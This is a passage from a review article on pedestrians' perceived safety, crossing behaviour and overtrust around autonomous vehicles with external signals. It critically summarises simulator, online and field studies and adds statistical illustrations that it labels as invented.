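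The order of the conditions is also a serious problem, because everyone saw the explained display last, after 15 crossings in front of a car that had stopped every time. Some of the relief may have come from getting used to the car. A second group that crossed five more times without an explanation would have shown how much. Participants may also have felt obliged to report better understanding after someone explained the display. Since nobody rated the display's attractiveness, the experiment cannot show whether people like a signal more once they understand it.

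A later experiment changed the timing of the signal instead. In *Data-Driven Causal Discovery for Pedestrians-Autonomous Personal Mobility Vehicle Interactions With eHMIs*, Liu, Li and colleagues had 42 people cross the path of an empty self-driving wheelchair. By screen and voice, the wheelchair announced "I will stop" before it braked, "I will stop" as it began to brake, or "I stopped" afterwards. The two early messages made the wheelchair's intentions easier to understand and produced more trust than the late one did. The order of the three messages varied between people, so practice is a less likely explanation here.

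Liu and colleagues then used a statistical method to work out which ratings influenced which. Suppose that understanding affects trust. If we subtract from each trust rating the part that understanding predicts, the remainder should be unrelated to understanding. If we instead subtract from each understanding rating the part that trust predicts, the remainder is usually still related to trust, provided that the data do not follow a bell curve. The method uses this difference to order the ratings from cause to effect.

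In the resulting model, people who understood the wheelchair could predict it better, and understanding and prediction both increased trust. All three reduced the sense of danger, and trust also led to relief.

This fits the idea that understanding comes first, but does not test it. The researchers set up the analysis so that no other rating could influence understanding, so it could not have shown that feeling relieved led people to judge the wheelchair easier to understand. The method also assumes that no unmeasured factor, such as a halo effect, raises or lowers several ratings together.

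### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers change only one thing.

| Explanation | A more attractive signal that is equally clear | The same signal, explained | Cheerful music before the encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | "Relaxed" and "calm" may rise, but not "safe" | No particular prediction | "Relaxed" and "calm" rise, but not "safe" |
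| Halo effect | All ratings rise, including clarity | Attractiveness rises if clarity improves the general impression | Little change |
| Affect heuristic | "Safe" rises in people who feel better | "Safe" rises in people who feel better | "Safe" rises |
| Understanding | Only attractiveness and perhaps pleasantness rise | All ratings rise | Perceived safety does not change |

The experiment with a more attractive signal would be the most useful to designers, but it is difficult to do well because changing how a signal looks can also change what it seems to mean, as the glow design did in Sydney. Researchers would need to change a light's styling while keeping its brightness, size, timing and pulse the same. They would first need to check with separate groups that the versions differed in attractiveness but not in clarity. They would also need about 90 participants, more than most of these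 studies have had, for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.3 standard deviations within the same people.

Factor analysis could show how far the scales overlap, but the Sydney experiment had too few people (25) to analyse its 33 ratings this way. The danger scale is a better example to follow. Its developers gave 22 questions to 340 people and found four groups of questions, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.81 between the groups. They then gave a 12-question version to 159 new people and compared three models. The model with a single factor fitted worst, the one with four related factors fitted better, and the one with a general danger factor plus four specific factors fitted best.

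A pedestrian study could look for a general factor behind safety, attractiveness and pleasantness in the same way, and check whether the ratings still differ enough to justify separate scores after accounting for that factor. All participants should see the same encounters. In the 340-person study, each person saw one of four videos that differed widely in danger, which probably made the general factor look stronger. Even with the same encounters for everyone, finding a general factor would not show what it was, since a halo effect or a good understanding of the signal could produce one.

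A different problem is that some people rate everything generously. Comparing changes within each person, as the Sydney data would allow, addresses this, and more encounters per person would make the comparison more precise. The virtual reality study that optimised a light panel has many encounters per person, but its software selected designs that each person was predicted to like on every measure. Showing designs in a random order would suit this question better.

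Researchers could also have one group rate the attractiveness of, say, 30 signals and another group rate how safe each one makes them feel. If the second group feels safest with the signals the first group finds most attractive, a halo effect or mood in individual raters can't explain the match, because nobody gave both ratings.

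## Do pedestrians who feel safer cross differently?

Sometimes they do. When an AV truthfully signals that it is yielding, pedestrians usually report feeling safer, and in several experiments they also set off sooner. But recent experiments have found each effect without the other. Some studies that report earlier crossing also did not observe people actually crossing.

### Measures of crossing behaviour

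The simplest measure is how long a pedestrian waits before stepping out. Researchers time the wait from a fixed moment, such as when the AV begins to brake, until she enters the road or presses a button to show that she would cross. A short wait can mean that she was confident, but also that she was impatient or that a gap in traffic came early.

Where vehicles do not stop, researchers often record the accepted gap, which is the time between two vehicles that a pedestrian is willing to cross in. They may also calculate the safety margin, which Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Wait or cross?*, define as the time between the pedestrian finishing her crossing and the next vehicle reaching her path. If $G$ is the gap, $D$ is how long she hesitates after the first vehicle has passed and $C$ is how long she takes to cross, the margin is

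$$M = G - D - C$$

At 1.2 m/s, a pedestrian crosses a three-metre lane in 2.5 seconds. If she hesitates for half a second, she has a margin of one second in a four-second gap and none in a three-second gap.

People judge gaps by more than time. *Designing Safer Pedestrian Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a virtual reality experiment at the University of Minho in Portugal, in which 41 people decided whether to cross between an ordinary car and an AV that followed two, three or four seconds behind it. When the AV did not slow down, people were more likely to cross if it was travelling at 50 km/h, the highest speed tested. The faster AV may have looked safer because it was further away. An AV three seconds away is 42 metres off at 50 km/h but only 29 metres off at 35 km/h.

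In other studies, participants hold down a button for as long as they feel safe to cross. This shows how their confidence changes as the vehicle approaches, which a single crossing decision cannot show. The button press is a continuous rating of perceived safety, although researchers often describe the results as crossing decisions.

Eye tracking shows where people look, how soon they notice the AV and how long they watch it. Gaze is hard to interpret without other measures, since a pedestrian may stare at an AV because she is worried or because its signal is useful.

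### Efficient crossing and safe crossing

Suppose an AV is going to stop for a pedestrian whatever she does, and its light band lets her set off two seconds sooner. She and everyone waiting behind the AV save two seconds. If she clears the road while the AV is still rolling, it may not need to stop at all, and Wilbrink and Oehl mention fewer unnecessary stops as a benefit of earlier crossing. These are gains in efficiency rather than safety, because the AV would not have hit her in either case. She may even be slightly less safe, because she now walks in front of a moving vehicle instead of a stationary one.

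To find out whether a signal makes crossing safer, researchers also need to test vehicles that do not yield and check whether the signal stops people from stepping out in front of them.

In a virtual reality experiment published in 2019, 28 participants stood at the kerb of a city street and held a button whenever they felt safe to cross. When a vehicle yielded, they held the button 65% of the time if it had no external interface, and between 74% and 76% of the time if it had one of four interfaces (a brake light on the front, a moving bar of light, a smiley or the word "WALK"). When a vehicle drove on, they held the button 19% of the time without an interface and between 17% and 20% with one.

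The interfaces therefore made people more ready to cross when it was safe, but did not measurably change how cautious they were when it was unsafe. The second result is unsurprising, because when a vehicle drove on, its interface stayed in its normal state and gave no warning.

The Portuguese experiment did include a warning. A steady light meant that the AV would yield and a flashing one meant that it would not, the reverse of what pulsing bands mean in many other studies. The researchers explained both signals beforehand. People set off later when the AV signalled that it would not yield, but a delay is safer only if the pedestrian then lets the AV pass. If she hesitates and then crosses anyway, $D$ in the formula above is larger and her margin is smaller.

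### Experiments that recorded both feelings and crossing

The virtual reality study by Colley and colleagues found a clear rise in perceived safety without a matching change in pedestrians' behaviour. On the scale from −3 to +3, perceived safety across all three roles averaged 0.64 without an external interface and 1.62 with one, and the researchers found no sign that the benefit differed between roles. Behaviour did differ:

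- **Pedestrians:** the interface had no significant effect on how long they waited before entering the street.
- **Drivers:** they entered the junction about 1.3 seconds sooner with the interface.
- **Cyclists:** they entered the junction about 1.4 seconds later with it.

The signal probably came too late to make pedestrians set off sooner. Participants complained that the light band started blinking only at the last moment, when the AV's braking had already shown that it would stop. Colley and colleagues now recommend a signal three to five seconds before the vehicle would arrive.

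The 2019 experiment supports this explanation. People held the button 79% of the time when the interface changed before the vehicle braked, 76% when it changed as braking began, and 70% when it changed afterwards, which is not far above the 65% without an interface. A late signal can still reassure people by confirming what they have already worked out, and they may remember that reassurance when they fill in the questionnaire.

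Pedestrians in the study by Colley and colleagues also had to watch a far lane, where human-driven cars did not stop and the AV's light gave no useful information. Their waiting times varied widely, with standard deviations of seven to nine seconds, so the study could have missed a change of a second or two. In two of the three traffic scenes, pedestrians entered the street after 13 to 14 seconds on average, although the AV was due to stop for them only after 18 seconds. If timing began at the start of the scene, some of them had left the kerb before the light could influence them.

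Pedestrians divided their gaze between the AVs and other traffic in much the same way with and without the interface. Across all three roles, how soon people looked at the AV was almost uncorrelated with how safe they felt (−0.04). People who watched the AV for longer reported slightly less mental effort, but this correlation (−0.11) accounts for only about 1% of the variation in effort.

In *Designing Safer Pedestrian Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles*, by contrast, people pressed the button to cross sooner when the AV signalled that it was yielding, but perceived safety did not increase. The AV's light came on 35 metres away and braking began at 25 metres, so the light informed people before the vehicle's motion did. The signals may not have reassured people because half of the messages said that the AV would not stop. Such a warning can be useful without making people feel safer, and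 a general question about safety would combine their responses to both kinds of message.

In the experiment by Wilbrink and Oehl, people felt safer and began to cross sooner with the light band, the smart glasses or both. As soon as the AV started braking, the glasses showed where it would stop.

These three experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results differ, but the timing of the signal is a plausible explanation. A signal can change when people set off if it arrives before they have interpreted the vehicle's motion, while a later one may change only how they feel about a decision they have already made.

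### What people say they would do

For *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025) surveyed 153 people online. Participants read a description of an AV approaching a zebra crossing and chose the answer closest to what they would do. They then read about an external interface with text, a walking figure, a speedometer and sound, saw a picture of it, and answered again. The researchers report that pedestrians with the interface "crossed earlier and more confidently", although participants only said what they would do and did not cross a road.

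The share who would cross immediately rose from 0.65% to 8.50%, or from one person to 13. The share who would wait for the AV to stop and then cross in front of it fell from 41% to 30%. When comparing the two situations, 80% said they felt safer with the interface and 15% less safe.

Of the 153 people, 122 said they felt safer, but the totals for the crossing question could result from only 23 people changing their answer. The totals cannot show whether more people switched in ways that cancelled out, or whether the people who felt safer were the ones who would cross earlier.

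The statistical test also wrongly treats the two sets of answers as coming from different people. About two-thirds of the test statistic comes from the 12 extra people who said they would cross immediately. Everyone answered the question without the interface first, so some may have guessed that the researchers expected the interface to help.

Besides, crossing immediately is not clearly an improvement, because it was the riskiest option. The options ranged from crossing as soon as the AV came into view to not crossing at all. People who cross immediately may be relying on the presence of an interface instead of waiting to see what it shows.

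In *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier (2023) used another online survey to ask 731 people about more specific habits. Participants watched short illustrated videos of three systems: light bands on the AV, an animated driver on its windscreen, and a row of connected poles with traffic lights along the road. They rated each statement from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high).

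| Statement | AV alone | Light bands | Animated driver | Connected poles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would feel safe during the crossing | 3.27 | 3.83 | 3.99 | 4.02 |
| I would cross before the AV had completely stopped | 2.32 | 2.59 | 2.60 | 2.63 |
| I would cross while using my phone or chatting | 2.14 | 2.20 | 2.23 | 2.33 |

Perceived safety rose by 0.56 to 0.75 points, but willingness to cross while distracted rose by less than 0.2 points, and that increase was statistically significant only with the poles. So people who feel safer do not necessarily expect to pay less attention. But few people like to admit that they would look at a phone in front of a moving car, and someone who answers a message while crossing may never have decided to do so, so the survey is better evidence of what people consider sensible than of how often they would be distracted.

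Bonneviot and colleagues nevertheless call these answers crossing behaviours and treat some of them as evidence of overtrust (relying on a vehicle or its signal more than its reliability justifies). The answers may point to overtrust, but observing people near real or virtual traffic would be a much stronger test.

Stated intentions are still worth collecting. In an earlier virtual reality study, participants wore a motion-tracking suit and could cross the road whenever they felt safe. On average, they moved forward faster when a yielding vehicle had an external interface, and the researchers concluded that the results resembled survey results. Surveys may therefore show the correct direction of the effect for a typical pedestrian but give a wrong estimate of how many people would act differently.

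### Repeated encounters with truthful signals

People can become more confident because they learn what a signal means, get used to the vehicle, or get better at the experimenter's task. In the 2019 experiment, each participant met a yielding vehicle nine times with each interface. Confidence increased with the two light displays and the smiley, which people had to learn to interpret. It hardly changed with the word "WALK", which they understood from the start, or with no interface, when there was no signal to learn.

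In *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles*, Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth (2022) tested the same people in three sessions within five days in Darmstadt, Germany. A real car approached at 20 km/h and either stopped about a metre away or drove past. It was either an ordinary car with a visible driver or a supposed AV with a hidden one. Participants stood still and held down a button while they felt safe to cross. The researchers analysed data from 17 of the 21 participants, excluding three who had discovered the hidden driver and one who did not finish.

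The score is the share of the car's approach, from 40 metres to two metres away, during which people held the button.

| Vehicle | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV that yielded | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary car that yielded | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AV that drove on | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary car that drove on | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Confidence in front of the yielding AV rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Confidence in front of the ordinary car rose more, and that increase was significant. An external interface cannot explain it, because the ordinary car had none. Practice probably explains much of it, since each session began with the ordinary car and people in the first session were still new to the task when they met it.

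The bottom two rows are reassuring because, over three sessions of truthful signals, people did not become noticeably bolder in front of vehicles that kept going. But the study tested 17 people in their twenties over less than a week, so we can infer little about what years of reliable signals would do.

Joisten and colleagues also compared two interfaces. One showed only that the vehicle was driving itself. The other also lit up the part of the band nearest the pedestrian and pulsed when the AV was yielding. By the third session, people with the fuller signal felt safe in every trial once the yielding AV was within ten metres, but confidence in the other group still dipped at about five metres. The researchers conclude that the fuller signal strengthens the effect of experience. The pattern is plausible, but the groups had only ten and seven people, and their overall scores did not differ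 significantly.

They also cite an earlier three-session video study in which people decided faster and felt safer as they gained experience. But in the Portuguese experiment, behaviour did not change significantly over three blocks of 48 trials. Those participants already knew what the signals meant, and the AV drove on in half of the trials, so they had little reason to assume that it would stop.

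### How well a rating predicts crossing

Most of these results are averages, so they cannot show whether the people who feel safer also step out sooner or take shorter gaps.

Ye and colleagues surveyed 603 people to study individual differences. Participants watched a virtual reality video of nine automated trucks passing in a convoy at 20 km/h, with the gaps between trucks growing from two seconds to nine. They pressed a button to choose a gap, then answered questions about how risky crossing would be. The average accepted gap was 5.35 seconds, and about 10% of people accepted gaps of three seconds or less.

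People who perceived more risk chose longer gaps. With the other factors in the model held constant, perceived risk one standard deviation higher went with a gap about half a standard deviation longer (standardised coefficient 0.49). This is a moderately strong relationship. If it were a simple correlation, perceived risk would account for about a quarter of the variation in accepted gaps.

Trust in automated trucks had almost no direct relationship with the chosen gap (−0.02). People with more trust saw somewhat less risk (−0.17), and multiplying this by the 0.49 link between perceived risk and chosen gap gives an indirect effect of only about −0.08. A design that increases trust might therefore do little to change crossing unless it also changes how dangerous the crossing seems. People who said they often broke traffic rules chose shorter gaps, even after the model allowed for perceived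 risk.

These figures probably overstate how well a rating predicts walking. Participants had to press the button at the last moment they felt safe to cross, so this measure of behaviour was partly a report of perceived safety. They answered the risk questions afterwards, and someone who had just chosen a long gap may have described the crossing as risky to justify their caution. Each participant also made only one choice, and the vehicles had no external interface.

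People also differ consistently in how safe they feel. In the 2019 experiment, people who felt safe for longer in front of yielding vehicles without an interface also felt safe for longer when the vehicles had one, with a correlation of 0.85. They also tended to feel safe for longer when vehicles without an interface drove on (0.66). A high score may therefore reflect a person's boldness as much as the quality of the signal. Comparing changes within each person would avoid this problem.

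Colley and colleagues recorded perceived safety and waiting time for every encounter, and their data are public. Other researchers could use the data to check whether the pedestrians whose perceived safety ratings rose most with the interface also reduced their waiting times most, although a relationship might be hard to detect because the signal came late.

For now, a perceived safety rating seems a fair guide to which gaps people say they would accept, but an unreliable one to when they will step out in front of a yielding AV. Other influences can easily outweigh a small difference in perceived safety. Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio (2022) mention time pressure, previous experience and what other pedestrians are doing.

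The study method also affects the results. Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler (2020), in *Comparison of methods to evaluate the influence of an automated vehicle's driving*, repeated one experiment in virtual reality, with a Wizard-of-Oz car, and with videos of each. Participants pressed a button as soon as they recognised what the vehicle intended to do. Their speed and accuracy differed between the four versions. Researchers should therefore be cautious about using button presses to predict how soon someone will step off a real kerb.

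## What happens when the signal reassures but the road is not safe?

Some pedestrians walk out in front of a vehicle that is not going to stop. In one simulator experiment, about a third of participants did so the first time an AV signalled that it was yielding and then drove on. A truthful signal can also lead people into danger, because an AV may stop and invite a pedestrian to cross while a vehicle in the next lane keeps going.

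Both cases involve overtrust. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) write in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* that people may overtrust a system because they underestimate how likely it is to fail or how bad the consequences would be. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so a pedestrian who ignores a reliable signal is also badly calibrated.

### Feeling safer in front of an AV that drives on

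Lau and colleagues' online study of a small AV and a bus-sized one gives the clearest evidence that a false signal can reassure people. Each of the 149 participants watched 12 clips of an AV approaching at 30 km/h in a shared space. The AV either braked or kept its speed, and it had no light band, a steady band or a band that began to pulse 25 metres away. The researchers had told participants that a pulsing band meant the AV was yielding, but in two clips the band pulsed and the AV drove on.

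The table averages the two vehicle sizes. The perceived safety figures for the yielding AV are calculated from the study's overall averages.

| Rating (1–7) | No band | Steady band | Pulsing band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety, AV yielded | 3.7 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Perceived safety, AV drove on | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Willingness to cross, AV yielded | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Willingness to cross, AV drove on | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

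The false signal raised perceived safety by 1.3 points compared with no band, about two-thirds of the rise from the same signal when it was true. Perceived safety was as high for an AV that drove on with its band pulsing as for one that braked without a band. Willingness to cross and trust that the vehicle would stop each rose by about the same amount whether the signal was true or false.

Participants could not have learned this trust from the clips, because half of the pulsing signals they saw were false. The trust probably came from the explanation at the start. They also had little time to notice the contradiction. Each non-yielding clip ended 1.7 seconds after the pulsing began, when the AV was 11 metres away, and the band took 1.5 seconds to complete one pulse.

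Reactions to the false signal varied widely, and some participants seem to have followed the light band while others discounted it. The average willingness to cross was slightly below the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of about two points. People who said the band had helped them decide were much more willing to cross (correlations of 0.81 for the small AV and 0.73 for the large one). Willingness to cross was more weakly correlated with saying that the vehicle's motion had helped (0.24 and 0.30).

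The perceived safety result has two weaknesses. The question was about the vehicle's behaviour, so some participants may have approved of the light as a safety feature without feeling safe. The steady band also raised the score, although it did not indicate whether the vehicle would yield. For the small AV, the further rise from steady to pulsing was not statistically significant after correction. The willingness ratings are harder to dismiss, because the question was about crossing in front of that vehicle at that moment. But participants did not actually cross, and Lau and colleagues acknowledge that speed is hard to judge on a home computer, which may have made people pay more attention to the light.

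### Walking out in front of it

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people would cross the road in front of an AV. Sixty participants each met an AV 50 times in a simulator at the University of Leeds, where they could walk across a projected street. The AV approached at 48 km/h and yielded in two-thirds of the ordinary encounters. Three-quarters of the yielding AVs had a pulsing white light band. For half of the participants, the band came on one second before the AV began braking, and for the others it came on one second after.

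In the first 36 encounters, the signal was always accurate. In the 37th, the signal came on when the AV was 38 metres away, but the AV did not slow down. Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 (36%) were on the road when it passed, and it hit some of them. Others had started to cross but noticed in time and stepped back.

Participants had previously met 12 AVs that drove past without a signal, and only four of the 53 were ever on the road when one passed. The false signal therefore made a large difference. The comparison makes participants look a little too cautious, though, because the researchers had excluded seven people who repeatedly walked out in front of AVs that did not yield, which they considered unrealistic.

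Pedestrians had little time to change their minds when an AV approached at 48 km/h. At that speed, it covers 38 metres in 2.8 seconds, while a person walking at 1.2 m/s needs 3.5 seconds to cross the simulated lane. Anyone who set off as soon as the light came on, and kept walking, would still have been on the road when the AV arrived.

Of the 28 people used to the early signal, 10 were on the road, compared with 9 of the 25 used to the late signal. The researchers had expected more mistakes in the early-signal group because those people had learned to act before the AV braked.

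In the smaller experiment by Holländer and colleagues, nobody crossed when the AV's display was wrong. Eighteen people each met a virtual AV 12 times. Its display showed a green figure when it would stop and a yellow hand when it would not. For nine of them, the display was wrong in the ninth encounter. The AV either drove on while showing the green figure or stopped while showing the yellow hand. Even the people for whom the AV had stopped waited. Perhaps they crossed only when the display and the vehicle's motion agreed.

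This result does not contradict the Leeds one. The display errors alternated between participants, so only four or five people saw the dangerous version. If each had a 36% chance of stepping out, the chance that none would was between 11% and 17%. The AV was also slower than in the Leeds study, at 30 km/h, which gave participants more time to see that it was not braking.

### Slowing for someone or something else

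A signal can mislead people without any equipment failing. An AV might signal as it slows for a traffic light, and a pedestrian might think it is yielding to her. Lee and colleagues studied this ambiguity in a virtual reality experiment that gave 29 people 90 opportunities each to cross between two approaching vehicles. The second vehicle always slowed. In 80% of encounters it was yielding to the participant, and in the rest it was joining a queue at a red light and would roll through the participant's path.

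The vehicle showed either no signal, a slowly pulsing cyan band or flashing headlights. Both signals came on when it began to brake, whatever its reason for braking. The researchers did not explain either signal, but British drivers commonly flash their headlights to show they are giving way, even though the UK's official rules do not endorse this.

Vehicles hit participants 14 times in the 522 encounters at the red light. Eleven collisions happened with the headlights, two with no signal and one with the cyan band. Five participants accounted for all 14 collisions, so the numbers depend heavily on a few individuals. Even so, the difference between the headlights and the other two conditions was statistically significant.

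The experiment did not record perceived safety, but Lee and colleagues report that an earlier study found no significant difference in how safe people felt when crossing in front of vehicles with these two signals. Two signals can therefore get similar safety ratings and still differ in how often they lead people into the path of a moving vehicle. Familiarity probably explains the difference in crossing. People already knew what flashing headlights meant and acted on them, whereas the unexplained band had little effect on when they crossed.

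### A truthful signal in the wrong lane

In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the danger from a second lane. Wearing eye-tracking virtual reality headsets, 45 participants aged 20 to 28 had to cross two lanes of AVs. The AVs in each lane travelled at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. In every trial, the AVs yielded in only one lane.

The AVs had either no interface or a text interface that addressed the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop") or described the vehicle ("Braking" or "Driving"). Ye and colleagues counted a participant as misled, whether or not she was hit, if she both looked at the non-yielding AVs and waited for them for an unusually short time compared with trials in which the yielding AVs had no interface.

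The table shows the percentage of participants misled by each message on the yielding AVs.

| Lane that yielded | Text on the non-yielding AVs | Misled by "Walk" | Misled by "Braking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | None | 53% | 11% |
| Far | "Stop" | 47% | 11% |
| Far | "Driving" | 9% | 7% |
| Near | None | 42% | 16% |
| Near | "Stop" | 4% | 31% |
| Near | "Driving" | 4% | 29% |

When the non-yielding AVs had no interface, the message "Walk" misled far more people than "Braking" did, probably because "Walk" sounds like advice about the whole street, while "Braking" describes one vehicle. Mixed traffic will often include both vehicles that signal and vehicles that do not.

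The results were less consistent when both lanes had text. When the near AVs yielded, "Braking" misled more people than "Walk" did. When the far AVs yielded, "Walk" misled nearly half of the participants even though the near AVs displayed "Stop". (The article's text attributes the last figure to a different pairing, but its statistical model agrees with the table.) Each percentage is based on only 45 trials, so it would be premature to choose a wording from these results.

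Participants nevertheless rated the text that addressed them ("Walk" or "Stop") as more useful and satisfying. When only the near AVs had an interface, people waited an average of 7.6 seconds with this text, 8.9 seconds with "Braking" or "Driving", and 11.7 seconds with no interface. Judged only by acceptance and waiting time, "Walk" and "Stop" would have seemed the better wording, although they misled more people when vehicles in the other lane had no interface.

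Ye and colleagues also measured how close people came to a collision. They counted a conflict as serious if the pedestrian left the vehicle's path less than 1.5 seconds before the vehicle reached it. In the near lane, serious conflicts were more likely when people had been misled by the far lane. They were also more likely among people who reported more trust in external interfaces, and less likely among those who said they understood the interfaces better. Participants reported their trust and understanding in questionnaires after the crossings, so these correlations cannot show that trust caused the conflicts, but they are a reason not to treat higher trust as a success in itself.

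### Better judgment and more dangerous crossings

An external interface can help pedestrians tell yielding vehicles from non-yielding ones and still cause more dangerous crossings. Signal detection theory shows how this can happen by separating a person's ability to distinguish two situations from their readiness to act.

Imagine that a pedestrian sums up everything she sees as a single amount of evidence that the AV will yield. The evidence is usually stronger when the AV really is going to yield, but the two cases overlap. She crosses if the evidence exceeds her threshold. Let $H$ be the proportion of yielding AVs she crosses in front of and $F$ the proportion of non-yielding AVs she crosses in front of. If the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread in both cases, her ability to distinguish them is

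$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Her threshold, measured from the average evidence for a non-yielding AV, is $-z(F)$.

Here is an invented example.

| | Crosses when AV yields | Crosses when AV does not yield | $d'$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interface | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 1.64 |
| With interface | 90% | 15% | 2.32 | 1.04 |

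With the interface, she distinguishes the two cases slightly better, but she also needs much less evidence before she crosses. This lower threshold triples her dangerous crossings. If she had kept her old threshold, the better evidence would have let her cross in front of 75% of yielding AVs with no increase in dangerous crossings.

The red-light experiment shows a similar pattern. While the vehicle was between 39 and 6 metres away, when its intention was hardest to judge, people started to cross in 21% of yielding encounters and 11% of red-light encounters if there was no signal. With flashing headlights, they did so in 34% and 17%. The headlights therefore raise $d'$ from 0.42 to 0.54 and lower the threshold from 1.23 to 0.95. The difference in $d'$ could easily be chance, and the calculation is rough because many participants had already crossed before the vehicle came within 39 metres.

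Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on how often vehicles fail to yield. The next table applies the invented rates to 10,000 encounters.

| AVs that do not yield | Extra crossings in front of yielding AVs | Dangerous crossings without interface | Dangerous crossings with interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |
| 10% | 1,800 | 50 | 150 |
| 1% | 1,980 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 1,998 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

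If one AV in a thousand fails to yield, the interface adds one dangerous crossing for about 2,000 useful ones. If each useful crossing saves two seconds, all 2,000 together save only a little over an hour. The dangerous crossing probably will not end in a collision, but it could kill the pedestrian.

The accuracy of the signal matters as well. Suppose that people cross in front of 5% of non-yielding AVs when there are no interfaces. With interfaces, they cross in front of only 4% of the non-yielding AVs whose light stays off, because its absence is a useful warning, but 40% of those whose light is falsely on. If $w$ is the share of non-yielding AVs that signal falsely, the overall rate of dangerous crossing is

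$$F = 0.04(1-w) + 0.40w = 0.04 + 0.36w$$

This exceeds the original 5% when $w$ is more than 1 in 36. If 10% of AVs do not yield and every yielding AV signals, the signal would have no net safety benefit once about 0.3% of all signals were false. The percentages are invented, but the 40% is close to what happened in the Leeds simulator.

### Trust and emotion after a failure

People react strongly to a false signal once they realise what has happened. After the two failures in the study by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, perceived risk averaged between 7.8 and 8.9 on a ten-point scale, and trust averaged between 1.6 and 2.4. In the experiment by Holländer and colleagues, average ratings of felt safety, trust in the display and confidence in the vehicle all dropped sharply, and seven of the nine people hesitated. Neither experiment measured valence, arousal or dominance, so it is unclear how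 much of the reaction was fear, anger or confusion.

This alarm came too late for the 19 people on the road in the Leeds simulator. It may also barely affect a study's results. Someone who rates her trust at 8 in 48 encounters and at 2 in two others still averages 7.76. A design can therefore score well overall even if it has twice led the same person into the path of a vehicle.

Holländer and colleagues found that ratings dropped after a wrong display but recovered in the very next encounter. The study's significance test does not confirm the drop, because it compares the groups over all 12 encounters, and the group that saw the error gave higher ratings overall. At the end, only two of the nine people who had seen a wrong display said that the vehicle had not behaved as expected. The other seven may have forgotten the error or blamed the display rather than the vehicle.

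The Leeds participants also regained most of their trust at once, but over the next 12 encounters both groups entered the road later than before the failure when the signal was on. Participants who were used to the early signal also reported less trust and more perceived risk than before the failure. At the second false signal, none of these 28 people were on the road when the AV passed, compared with 5 of the 25 who were used to the late signal.

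Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that an early signal gave people time to check whether the AV was really slowing. A pedestrian who sees the light only after braking has begun gains little from it if they wait longer. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had predicted the opposite result, so the study needs repeating.

Trust can recover quickly without being overtrust, because after one false signal in 19 it is reasonable to believe that the next one will probably be true. The danger is that the pedestrian stops checking the AV's motion before she steps out, which a trust rating cannot show. In the red-light experiment, people became more careful. Nine of the 11 collisions with flashing headlights happened in the first two of the six red-light encounters, and participants increasingly either crossed promptly while the vehicle was far away or did not cross. These experiments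 lasted about an hour at most, so they provide little evidence about whether such caution would last through months of accurate signals.

### Are false signals too rare to matter?

False signals are probably much rarer on real roads than in experiments, which have to include enough of them to study. One signal in 19 was false at the first failure in Leeds, and half of the pulsing signals were false in the online study. No manufacturer could sell a system that failed this often. We therefore cannot estimate from these experiments how many people false signals would injure, and crash records are a better source for that.

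In signal detection theory, however, a pedestrian who expects nearly every AV to yield has good reason to lower her threshold for crossing, which leaves her less prepared for the rare one that doesn't. After seeing 18 truthful signals in the main experiment, a third of the Leeds participants walked into the road when the false one appeared. Pedestrians on real streets may see thousands of truthful signals before a false one.

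An AV can also mislead pedestrians even when it works perfectly. This can happen when it slows for a traffic light or another pedestrian, or when the street has several lanes. These situations are common, and better engineering of the AV's signal light would not prevent the problem.

### Does the vehicle's motion protect people?

The vehicle's motion does protect many people. In the online study, willingness to cross differed by an average of 2.1 points between AVs that braked and those that did not, slightly more than the 1.8-point difference between the pulsing band and no band. In Leeds, nearly two-thirds of participants were not on the road at the first failure. At the red light, people started to cross during the ambiguous part of the approach about half as often as they did when the vehicle was yielding to them, although only its speed distinguished the two situations.

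Lau and colleagues also cite an earlier study with a real vehicle, in which people relied mainly on the vehicle's motion when its light contradicted that motion. This study is the best evidence that the simulator results overstate the danger. Real vehicles may be easier to judge than videos, and they give people a stronger reason to be careful.

Pedestrians can tell from a vehicle's motion whether it is stopping, but only if they watch it for long enough. At 38 metres, an AV that will start braking one second later looks the same as one that will not brake at all. On a street with several lanes, pedestrians also have to watch the right vehicle, and a "Walk" signal often made people look less at the vehicle that was not stopping.

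### Training, messages and automatic braking

Holländer and colleagues recommend training pedestrians and agreeing on one signalling language for all AVs. Kaleefathullah and colleagues want people to learn that a signal may be meant for someone else. Neither experiment tested these recommendations. The link between understanding interfaces and having fewer serious conflicts offers some support, but it is limited because those participants rated their own understanding.

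Training could also make matters worse if it covers only what a signal means. The Leeds participants had read that the light meant the AV was yielding, and those in the online study had received similar instructions. A common signal language would prevent some confusion but has the same risk. The flashing headlights caused the most collisions because people recognised them. A useful test would teach one group what a signal means and another group both its meaning and its limits, then show both groups a false signal.

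More informative messages have somewhat better support. When the other lane had no interface, messages that described the vehicle misled far fewer people than messages that instructed the pedestrian. However, people looked at the descriptive text for longer, and it worked less well in some combinations. An AV could instead signal only when every lane is safe, but in their two-lane experiment, Tran and colleagues found no reduction in collisions when AVs shared information this way.

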